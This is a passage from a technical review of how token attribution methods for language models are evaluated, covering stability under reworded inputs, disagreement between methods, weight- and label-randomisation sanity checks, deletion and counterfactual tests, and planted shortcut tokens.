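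Ivankay and colleagues' main example is a news item about Romania, where a few word swaps reduced the correlation between the IG scores before and after to −0.07, while the probability of the class "World" only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. But one swap replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which changes the event described, so a faithful attribution could reasonably change too. A reader would also notice many of the most frequent swaps, which include "reuters" to "goldman", "film" to "cinematographic" and "great" to "whopping". The 2022 follow-up on transformers addresses this by measuring the change in attribution relative to how perceptible the change in text is.

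Sinha and colleagues ran a similar search against IG with a padding baseline. They used DistilBERT, RoBERTa and a BERT-base model that they had trained to resist adversarial inputs. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the original and new scores when the search replaced fewer than 10% of the words, which means one word in a 15-word sentence. "Chosen" swaps are those that changed the attribution most, and "random" swaps were picked at random from the same candidates.

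| Model | Film reviews (SST-2), chosen | SST-2, random | AG News, chosen | AG News, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RoBERTa | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| BERT, adversarially trained | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.63 |

On DistilBERT and SST-2, a random swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.80, which is more than half of the drop to 0.65 that an adversary causes. The random-swap result matters more for ordinary users, who rarely face an attacker but often reword a prompt. The averages slightly overstate stability because Sinha and colleagues counted negative correlations as zero.

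In these studies, "the same prediction" means the same class. In one of Sinha and colleagues' examples, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". DistilBERT still calls it negative, but its confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.57. This corresponds to a fall in the logit from 3.9 to 0.3, so little remains of the output that IG was explaining. RoBERTa is better evidence of instability, because its attributions changed even though its average confidence stayed at 0.98 after four swaps. However, the new sentences were less natural. On SST-2, their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under GPT-2, was about twice that of the originals.

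People can also train models so that their gradients mislead, as Wang and colleagues showed in 2020.

### Reworded prompts in generative models

Newer studies of generative models mostly test other kinds of attribution, so they give only indirect evidence about gradients. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after, using the Jaccard index (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one). The index averaged 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Two sets of five tokens that share three have an index of 0.43. Ten prompts are too few to rank the models, but the changes are large for such a small edit.

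*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests methods that find which parts of a conversation led a model to an unsafe answer. Paraphrasing the user's messages lowered the F1 score for finding the right messages from 61.9 to 46.9, while the score for finding the right passages fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. The researchers kept the assistant's replies and the evidence labels fixed, but the model might have replied differently to the paraphrased messages, in which case the old labels could be wrong.

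Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, blame much of the instability on redundancy. Long prompts often repeat instructions or facts, and a small rewording can then move credit from one copy to another. They propose scoring each part of a prompt by the information it gives about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt gives. In their example, A and B both tell someone to turn left at the second block, and they say A should get the credit and B almost none. Their formula gives both zero because each adds nothing once the other is present, a weakness it shares with leave-one-out (LOO). They also state that adding a redundant part never changes the other scores, but under their formula, adding a copy of A lowers A's score to zero.

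### When two methods disagree

Two attribution methods can also give different scores for the same input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. In a later survey, 86% of responses described either choosing between methods arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite, or having no way to choose.

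For text, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on an LSTM, a recurrent network, that classified AG News articles. Among the 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average article, Gradient norms and Gradient×Input shared 61%, compared with 25% expected by chance. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank in both lists. This measure is very strict, because adding one new word at the top of a list moves every other word down a rank. The old and new lists would share 10 of 11 words, but no word would have the same rank in both.

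In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared IG, LIME, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP on five datasets, using a BiLSTM and a transformer, DistilBERT. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, passes differences from a baseline back through the network. The average τ between methods was 0.43 on the BiLSTM. On DistilBERT it was 0.11, which means that two methods ordered about 55% of word pairs the same way. On SST-2, the τ between IG and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

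Neely and colleagues argue that agreement between methods is a poor test of quality, because several rankings may be equally faithful, each capturing only part of what a model does. Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with IG, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so a mismatch between them need not be an error.

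This defence doesn't apply to all of Neely and colleagues' results. One of their SHAP approximations, Grad-SHAP, uses random samples to estimate nearly the same quantity as IG. The two methods had a τ of 0.65 to 0.97 on the BiLSTM but only 0.39 to 0.55 on DistilBERT. Since the quantities are so similar, much of the disagreement probably comes from sampling error or different settings. As Neely and colleagues say, methods in the same family are not interchangeable.

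Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that their attributions are correct, because developers can train a model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by adding agreement to the model's training objective.

### Whether an unstable attribution is wrong

When an attribution changes but the prediction does not, critics often conclude that the attribution method is unfaithful. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that the model may have reached the same answer in a different way. With two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same answer half the time.

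They built a two-part classifier to show that this can happen. The first part selects 20% of the words in a film review, and the second sees only those words, so we know which words the decision used without any attribution method. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the prediction but changed the selection. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the SST-2 reviews had a version for which the model selected none of the same words, even when a synonym counted as the same word. This rose to 50.5% with 20% replaced.

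An ordinary transformer doesn't make such an all-or-nothing selection, so its reliance on words may shift more gradually. The experiment shows that the same answer can come from different words, but not that this caused the changes Sinha and colleagues measured. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a similar case in a decoder-only model, Llama-3.2-3B. The model gave the correct answer, 10, for two of several wordings of a counting task, but the vector entering layer 26 decoded to 10 for one of the two and 8 for the other.

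Gradient attributions can reverse even when the output barely changes. Suppose a model's negative score is max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ = 1.01 is the strength of "dreadful" and x₂ = 1 is that of "unwatchable". The gradients are 1 and 0. Replacing "dreadful" with a slightly milder word lowers x₁ to 0.99. The score only falls from 1.01 to 1, but the gradients become 0 and 1. Both sets of gradients are correct, because the score equals the larger strength, which is now that of "unwatchable".

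The function f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 · sin(1000x₁) always stays within 0.01 of x₁ + x₂, but its gradient with respect to x₁ swings between −9 and 11, and a change of about 0.003 in x₁ is enough to move it from one extreme to the other. This is a small-scale version of a shattered gradient. Each value is the correct slope at its point, but an auditor would be wrong to read it as the importance of x₁.

LOO helps tell these cases apart. In the second function, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by about x₁ before and after the small change, so the LOO scores barely change while the gradient jumps. This points to a fault in using the gradient to measure importance. In the first function, the larger LOO score moves from x₁ to x₂ along with the gradient, which suggests that the model's reliance on the words has changed. However, both LOO scores are at most 0.01 because either word alone is nearly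 enough, so an auditor should also remove both words together.

Sinha and colleagues used LOO only to decide which words to replace first. Their LIME results are the nearest substitute, since LIME also depends on the effects of removing words and uses no gradients. After random swaps of fewer than 10% of the words on SST-2, LIME's correlations were 0.79 for DistilBERT and 0.76 for RoBERTa, about the same as IG's 0.80 and 0.81. Some of the instability may therefore come from the models. But LIME is random, so its scores can differ between two runs on the same sentence. Repeating LIME without a swap would have been a useful control.

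Ju and colleagues suggest stricter tests that exclude low-confidence predictions and use models trained to resist adversarial inputs. Excluding low-confidence predictions would remove cases like the "exasperating flick". Using adversarially trained models looks less promising, because the adversarially trained BERT had the least stable IG scores of the three models Sinha and colleagues tested. The training may not be the cause, though, since they didn't test an ordinary BERT-base.

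Their objection defends the attribution method but is less reassuring for an auditor. If the CV screener really relies on the degree in one wording and on the name in the next, each attribution may be faithful to its own text, but neither supports a general claim about what the screener relies on.

### Stable scores that explain nothing

A method can give stable attributions without using the model. One that gives every token a score of 1 never changes its attribution, although correlations are undefined for constant scores. Scoring by position alone, mentioned earlier, gives a correlation of 1 under any one-for-one swap. A fixed list of sentiment words would also do well if it gave synonyms equal scores.

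Some reports of stability are therefore less impressive than they seem. Pramanik and colleagues report that the evaluation scores of HETA, their method based on second derivatives, changed by less than 1% when they varied temperature and other sampling settings. These settings don't affect the model's logits for a fixed text and target token, so the plain gradient of a logit would not change at all.

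In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) judged the faithfulness of interpretation methods by stability, sensitivity and tests that remove words. They found that how faithful a method appears can vary substantially with the criterion.

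## Randomisation tests, from images to text

In a randomisation test, researchers destroy what a model has learned, compute the attributions again and check whether the scores have changed. They use these tests to catch methods that ignore the model, such as a fixed list of sentiment words, which would give stable attributions but the same ones for every model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the two standard versions for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

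### Random weights and random labels

The first test replaces trained weights with random numbers. In the cascading form, the researcher randomises the weights from the output layer down, recomputing the attribution after each step, until no trained weights remain. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In the other form, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact.

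In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of two sets of small images, MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST clothes, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The shuffled labels were unrelated to the images, so the networks could only memorise them, and they did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

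The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which weights a network's last convolutional feature maps by their gradients. Guided BackProp, which runs an ordinary backward pass but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Its maps changed when the network was trained on random labels, but they still highlighted most of the digit.

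Guided BackProp's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool for marking sharp changes in brightness that uses no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with one convolutional layer. In this network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which ReLUs are active in the 3 × 3 area around it. The same ReLUs are active throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there, but a different set is active at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

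Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients keep the outline of the object because they multiply by the input. An MNIST background consists of zeros, so multiplying the image by any gradient, even random numbers, leaves the digit visible. On Inception v3, a bird was still visible in the maps after randomising the weights in several blocks. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values, but for signed scores it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

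A method that gives the same scores for a trained and a random network can't help anyone debug the trained one. Sarpong and Commey call both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. For example, a program could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and give each token the next number. It would pass both tests because its scores would change completely after any randomisation, even though they would explain nothing about the model.

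### Opposite results on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the cascading test on a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews. They used IG with and without multiplying by the difference between input and baseline. On Inception, this multiplication kept the picture's outline visible. On BERT, the median cosine similarity between old and new token scores was close to zero for both versions as soon as the classifier layer was randomised. The highlighted words also looked quite different after training on shuffled labels, though the paper gives no similarity score for that test.

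They conclude that attributions are more sensitive to random weights on text than on images. They attribute this to each token's score being a sum over all the entries of its embedding, which lets positive and negative terms cancel and leaves little of the input's own pattern in the score. However, their main comparison used cosine similarity for text and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, for images. Spearman correlations, which they also computed, were near zero for both text and images after the first step.

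Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa on four datasets. For each of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, they compared a trained model with an "untrained" one and with a second trained model that differed only in its random starting weights. The table gives the average Jaccard index, in percent, for the 25% of tokens with the highest scores.

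| Method | Two trained models | Trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two lists of randomly chosen tokens would have an index of about 14. An index of 69 means that the two lists share roughly 82% of their tokens. In one news item about Nokia's share price, the gradient picked the same eight tokens for both models, including "down", "shares", a comma and a full stop.

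### How untrained the model was

Much of this conflict arises because Zafar and colleagues randomised only a small part of their model. Their classifiers consist of a pretrained encoder, a step that averages its output vectors, and two layers on top. In the "untrained" model, only those top two layers are random. For a model the size of BERT-base, they hold about 0.4 million of some 110 million weights. The "untrained" model's encoder was an exact copy of the trained model's, including any fine-tuning of the encoder's last two layers. The second trained model could have had different weights in those encoder layers, so its encoder may have matched the first trained model's less closely than the "untrained" model's did.

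Some of the "untrained" models could still separate positive from negative reviews quite well. On SST-2, which has two classes of nearly equal size, the four models were right on 21%, 22%, 30% and 80% of the texts, while guessing would give about 50%. Swapping the two labels of a model that is right 21% of the time would make it right 79% of the time, so it does distinguish the classes. On the longer IMDB reviews, two of the four models also scored well below 50%, at 20% and 27%. A faithful attribution for these models should therefore still highlight the words that express sentiment, although Zafar and colleagues treat the low accuracies as what one would expect of an untrained model.

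The preserved encoder can't be the whole explanation, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues' first step also left the encoder intact and their scores changed anyway. The two groups also differed in how they reduced each token's scores to one number, with Zafar and colleagues taking the L2 norm and Kokhlikyan and colleagues taking a signed sum.

Suppose an encoder reduces each review to a single number h, and the classifier multiplies h by a weight w. Each token's signed score is then w times a value that depends only on the encoder. A new random w changes the size of all the scores and perhaps their sign, but not the ranking of the tokens by norm, so by Zafar and colleagues' measure the method is insensitive to the randomisation. The cosine similarity between the original and new signed scores is 1 for half of the random draws and −1 for the other half, so it averages zero.

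Part of this argument also holds for real encoders, which produce many numbers. The last layer is linear, and a random initialisation is as likely to produce the weights w as −w. Changing the sign of w changes the sign of every gradient and IG score. If the researcher keeps explaining the same class, the similarities between old and new signed scores are therefore spread symmetrically around zero, whatever the encoder does. Their median would be zero even if the ranking by absolute value never changed. The spread is more informative, because the similarities would be near 1 and −1 if randomisation only flipped the signs of the attributions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that Spearman correlations vary more for text than for images, although short sentences would also increase the spread by chance. The same symmetry affects the signed correlations for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency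 Maps*.

Sign changes may also explain part of the low overlap for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on texts with some tokens replaced. Its scores are signed, so if a random layer swaps the labels, words that supported a prediction now count against it. On SST-2, only DistilRoBERTa's labels were not swapped, and its KernelSHAP overlap was 33, compared with 14 to 23 for the other three models. But two trained DistilRoBERTa models had an overlap of 62 with each other, so KernelSHAP evidently responded to more than a change of sign.

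One result doesn't fit the idea that the overlap comes from preserved knowledge of sentiment. The "untrained" DistilRoBERTa classified only 46% of the IMDB texts correctly, close to chance, yet the overlap of its gradient norms with the trained model's was 66. Perhaps the model still ordered reviews by sentiment but put the dividing line in the wrong place. Or part of the overlap may come from properties of the tokens that have little to do with the task. Finding out would require randomising the encoder as well, which Zafar and colleagues suggest as future work, and reporting both norms and signed scores.

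### Two seeds, two explanations

The first column of the table compares two models trained on the same data, with different random starting weights in the top layers. The models gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts, but their attributions often differed. For IG on RoBERTa, the overlap was only 35 to 37 on three of the four datasets. In one example, both BERT models gave a positive label to a review that begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn", but their six highest-scoring tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common.

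Zafar and colleagues describe this as a test of implementation invariance, although their models don't compute the same function. The models usually agree on the label, but two functions can have the same sign at a point and different slopes there, in which case a faithful method should give different scores. Ju and colleagues' point about reworded texts also applies, since two models can reach the same answer from different words.

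The result matters to an auditor either way. If a company retrains its CV screener with a new random seed, attributions from the old version may not describe the new one, even if the ratings hardly change.

### Removal tests on a model with random layers

Zafar and colleagues also replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, starting with the highest-scoring ones, until the predicted class changed. The table gives the percentage of tokens they had to replace for BERT on SST-2. A lower percentage is better.

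| Order of removal | Trained model | "Untrained" model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 61 | 49 |
| Gradient norm | 50 | 42 |
| SmoothGrad | 46 | 41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 38 | 43 |
| KernelSHAP | 22 | 26 |

The attributions beat random order even on the "untrained" model. This also holds in 56 of 60 comparisons across the models and datasets, leaving out RoBERTa on IMDB, where almost no removal changed the prediction. (The paper's text names DistilBERT as the exception, but the figures belong to RoBERTa.)

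They count this as a failure of the attribution methods, which seems wrong. A random network is still a function, and a good attribution should predict how that function responds when tokens are removed. An ideal method would therefore beat random order on every network. The result does undermine the habit of treating a good removal score as a sign that the model has learned something sensible, so the recommendation to report the score for an untrained model as well is useful.

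*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard software found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) The researcher computes a statistic T for the trained model and for B copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high) / (B + 1),

so with 100 copies it can't fall below about 0.01. For attributions, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the scores and the effects of real interventions.

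That choice has the same problem. If the intervention is to remove one token, leave-one-out scores have a correlation of 1 with the effects, both in the trained model and in every random copy. The p-value is then 1, the worst possible, even though leave-one-out predicts the effects perfectly. The test works better when T measures a property claimed of the trained model, such as the share of the total score that falls on "companies" when the model predicts "are". If that share is just as large in random copies, the attribution is no evidence that the model learned to use the subject during training.

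### Objections from image research

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only the digit, so it may be reasonable for the maps of both a trained and a random network to highlight it. They built tasks in which the right map differs from the obvious one. In the first, a network detected whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In the second, pictures combined a digit with a rectangle or circle, and one network identified the digit while another identified the shape. In the third, each image joined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. On all three tasks, both Guided BackProp and the plain gradient gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks.

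This is reasonable evidence that Guided BackProp's maps sometimes depend on the model. But it consists mostly of example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. And for an ordinary photo classifier, the map would still look the same if the classifier were broken. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Their objection also applies to text. Both text studies used SST-2, where a few emotional words stand out in most sentences, so the attributions for a trained and a random model might highlight the same words for different reasons.

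In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues reported in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that results from the randomisation test conflict with those from removal tests. Guided BackProp and several forms of LRP scored badly when the weights were randomised, but clearly beat the gradient, Gradient×Input and IG when the researchers covered parts of the image in order of attribution score.

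The lower layers keep their trained weights for most of a top-down cascade. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the random layers above them can't either, so a faithful method should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron combines two equal-sized groups of activations with random weights, and one group is at least 10 times as large as the other. A result by Binder and colleagues implies that the small activations contribute more than the large ones in at most about 3% of draws.

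Connections that skip layers preserve even more. When the researchers randomised a layer in ResNet-34, an image network with such connections, the logits before and after were still strongly correlated. The output is roughly the sum of two parts, A and B, and only A depends on the randomised weights. The explanation of B should stay the same, so a method could score better on the test by leaving B out or adding noise. Transformers have the same structure, since every block adds its output to the residual stream.

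The third problem is the similarity measure. Binder and colleagues prove that random noise achieves practically the best possible SSIM score in this test, because noise is unrelated to anything it is compared with. Noisy methods therefore score well, and gradients are often noisy. They conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affected the explanation, not to rank methods.

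Other measures have the opposite bias. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests explanations of a transformer for medical images. After full randomisation, the top 10% of patches in one non-negative map had an overlap of 0.109 with those in the original, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure of the test. Non-negative scores of similar size always have a high cosine similarity. For instance, the scores (5, 4, 5, 4) and (4, 5, 4, 5) rank the tokens in opposite ways but have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Gradient norms over tokens are also non-negative, so cosine similarity could easily mislead in a test on text too.

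*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested an LRP variant on an image network and, like Zafar and colleagues, randomised only the top layers. With the last three layers random, the new map had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56, so the result depends on the metric.

### Repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two new versions of the weight test. The first reduces noise by averaging each attribution over 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing it with the average for the randomised model. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers can't pass their features on. In tests on ImageNet, the gradient-based methods did worse than before, as expected if noise had been helping them. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank a little, from about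 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another. Noise therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference between the methods.

The second version does without a similarity measure. It sorts the scores into bins, computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative rise after randomising the whole model:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

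The idea is that a fully random model should have a more disordered explanation. No method performed best on all the datasets and networks.

Neither repair suits text without further work. Adding noise to embeddings produces vectors that match no word. Averaging also tests a smoothed version of the method, when the user may rely on the original. The entropy version ignores which token has which score. If the trained model's scores are (5, 0, 0, 0) and the random model's are (0, 0, 0, 5), the entropy doesn't change and the result is zero, although the explanation has moved from the first token to the last. A sentence of 20 tokens also gives a very rough histogram of scores. Hedström and colleagues tested only image models, so it is unclear how much these problems matter in practice.

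### What an edge detector for text might be

The edge detector was a convincing comparison because it showed what an explanation could look like without a model. A text counterpart would score tokens using only the input and perhaps the architecture. Three properties seem likely candidates for the basis of those scores.

The length of a token's embedding is one factor that can affect Gradient×Input scores even when a model's layers are random. If a gradient consists of independent random numbers, the typical size of its dot product with an embedding is proportional to the embedding's length. For two tokens whose embeddings have lengths 3 and 1, the longer one gets the larger absolute score about 80% of the time. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that training gives unimportant words short embeddings. Where that holds, Gradient×Input on a model with random layers would tend to pick out words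 that look important to a reader.

In BERT, gradient norms are biased in the other direction. BERT normalises each token's summed embedding before the first layer, which divides the gradient by the standard deviation of that sum. Other things being equal, a token whose sum has half the standard deviation of another's has twice the gradient norm. This factor does not depend on the later layers' weights. Zafar and colleagues' trained and "untrained" models had identical embeddings, so this factor may account for some of the overlap between them.

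Word frequency is another candidate. TF-IDF gives a word a high score if it is common in one text and rare in the rest. A heat map of these scores would highlight names and unusual content words, and many readers would find it plausible. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses TF-IDF as a control for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors of models including Llama and Qwen3. The probes did not outperform TF-IDF in every model and layer. A similar control for token attributions would be easy to run.

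The third candidate is position. In a decoder, the last token's vector reaches the output directly through the residual connections, while other tokens reach it only through attention. With small random queries and keys, a head spreads its attention almost evenly, so each of 100 tokens gets a weight of about 0.01. If the path through the values is otherwise as strong as the residual path, the last token in a one-layer model has about 100 times the influence of any other token. Attention flow ranked tokens in Qwen3 models almost exactly by position, so it behaves much like an edge detector. In trained models, attention sinks add a bias towards the first tokens.

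Neither text study compared its attributions with embedding length, word frequency or position, so it is unclear how closely a random transformer's attributions follow these properties. Researchers could measure their combined effect by keeping the embeddings, randomising every block and computing unsigned scores over many random draws. Tokens that score highly in most draws do so because of the input and the architecture, so the trained model's attribution is interesting where it differs from this pattern.

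### Decoder-only models and shuffled tokens

Nobody seems to have published a weight-randomisation test of token attributions on a decoder-only language model in 2025 or 2026. The closest work studies other methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes on Pythia-160m, a small decoder-only model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors for their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the last layer still explained 38% after all the transformer blocks had received random weights. The trained model did better, but most of the information that a careless researcher might have credited to it was already in the embeddings. This fits Binder and colleagues' argument about connections that skip layers.

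Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's activations into interpretable features, have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that they find apparently meaningful features even in transformers with random weights. These findings make it more important to run the missing test on token attributions, but they don't predict its result, because a probe learns from labelled examples and can use any information that remains in the vectors, whereas an attribution has no such training.

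The label test is harder to transfer to text because in next-token prediction the labels are part of the text itself. A researcher could keep every passage intact and replace each target token with one drawn from elsewhere in the corpus. A model might memorise these targets on a small corpus, as the image networks did, but on a large one it could learn little except how common each token is. Its logits would then hardly depend on the prompt, all the gradients would be close to zero, and nearly any method would pass the test. Shuffling the words inside each passage wouldn't help much, because it changes the inputs as well as the labels.

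The test is more useful when applied to fine-tuning. A company could fine-tune two copies of the same language model to screen CVs, one on the real ratings and the other on the same ratings shuffled among the applicants. Both would start with the same knowledge of English, so any difference in their attributions would come from fine-tuning. To memorise shuffled ratings, a model has to use whatever distinguishes one CV from another, such as the applicant's name. If replacing the names changed the second model's ratings much more than the first's, but an attribution method gave names no more weight in the second model, the method would have failed to show what that model learned.

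## Tests on tasks where the right tokens are known

Nobody has a record of which tokens a language model used to make a prediction, so researchers score attribution methods indirectly. Some delete the tokens a method ranks highest and check whether the output changes. Others train a model to depend on a cue they planted, or use a task such as choosing between "is" and "are", where grammar determines which word should matter. The method that scores best often differs from one test to another.

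### Deleting tokens from a decoder's input

Most of the scores in earlier sections come from deletion tests. Besides comprehensiveness, these include sufficiency, which measures how much a prediction changes when only the top-ranked tokens remain. Both use the change in output to measure the importance of the missing tokens. But an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, trains on intact documents, so its output may instead change because text with missing tokens is unlike its training data.

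Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. The model's training must have covered the changed inputs, which is their validity condition, and the scores must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance. By this definition, a deletion test can't establish faithfulness for an ordinary decoder, however well the scores predict the test's results.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced important words instead of deleting them. They fine-tuned three language models as editors that fill gaps in a text to fit a given label. For each test sentence, they masked the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores, and an editor filled the gaps to fit the second most likely label. If the prediction didn't switch, they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. In "a thrilling film",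 an editor can switch the label by replacing "thrilling", but replacing "a" would have little effect. A method that needs fewer masked tokens to switch the prediction therefore counts as more faithful.

The experiment used two versions of Gemma-2B, one fine-tuned for each classification task and one tuned only to follow instructions. A changed text counted as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of such texts for the instruction-tuned model on SST-2 film reviews, for each attribution method used to choose the tokens.

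| Treatment of the chosen tokens | Gradient norm | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor replaces them (range over three editors) | 1.4–8.3 | 1.3–10.9 | 1.7–6.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Hiding them from attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |

Even plain deletion produced unusual text four times as often with tokens chosen by KernelSHAP as with tokens chosen by gradient norm, so a deletion test that compares the two methods partly measures how unusual the remaining text is.

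For the fine-tuned model, almost no text counted as out of distribution under any treatment. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to damaged text. Alternatively, a model trained only to output labels may no longer give informative likelihoods. The rankings of attribution methods support their explanation, though, because the rankings were similar across all treatments for the fine-tuned model but only across the three editors for the instruction-tuned model.

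The next table gives the average percentage of tokens masked with the smallest editor, Pythia-1.4B. Lower is better, and sentences whose label never switched count as 50%.

| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 42.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 40.8 | 43.1 |
| Gradient×Input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
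| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

On the instruction-tuned model, every method is within five points of random order, and on AG News articles no method consistently beats random order. The poor result for Integrated Gradients (IG) is weak evidence against the method, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five points on the path, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues needed at least 20. The test also suits the gradient norm, which assumes that a word changes in the most effective direction. The editor can change a word in any direction, so a method that correctly measured each word's contribution might do worse.

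### Deletion by chance

Zhao and Shan proposed two tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, that remove tokens at random instead of removing a fixed set. Soft-NS measures sufficiency. It keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness by using those probabilities to remove tokens instead of keeping them. Both tests compare the model's predicted distribution before and after removal.

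Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that these tests favour methods with large average scores. The scores (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) rank the same token highest, but the first set keeps 1.2 tokens on average and the second keeps 2.4. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and IG kept 18. Random scores then beat IG on Soft-NS, 0.132 to 0.089.

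The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the text. In the example, a power of about 2.7 brings the second set down to 1.2 tokens as well. After correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, Llama and Mistral. But on comprehensiveness, random scores still beat raw attention on one model and Gradient×Input on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text was kept or removed.

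Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA with Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so part of HETA's large lead on those measures may come from the size of its scores. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the correction also leaves the distribution problem unsolved, because a zero embedding still matches no word.

A second version of the test freezes the attention weights at their original values, so it measures only the information that each token supplied, which is what CP-LRP is meant to describe. In the usual version, the model redistributes its attention after tokens are removed. A method could therefore do well on one version and badly on the other even if it measures its intended quantity correctly.

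### Planting a shortcut

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) insert tokens that determine the label into some of the training data, so the right tokens are known. In the simplest case, they add two invented tokens to the vocabulary, one for each class. They copy some real texts, insert one of the tokens at a random position, and set the label to match the token, regardless of the rest of the text. The copies make the training set 20% larger.

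They also tried two harder shortcuts. In one, the class token counts only if another invented token appears in the same text. In the other, the label depends on which of two invented tokens comes first. For both, they inserted single tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not predict the label.

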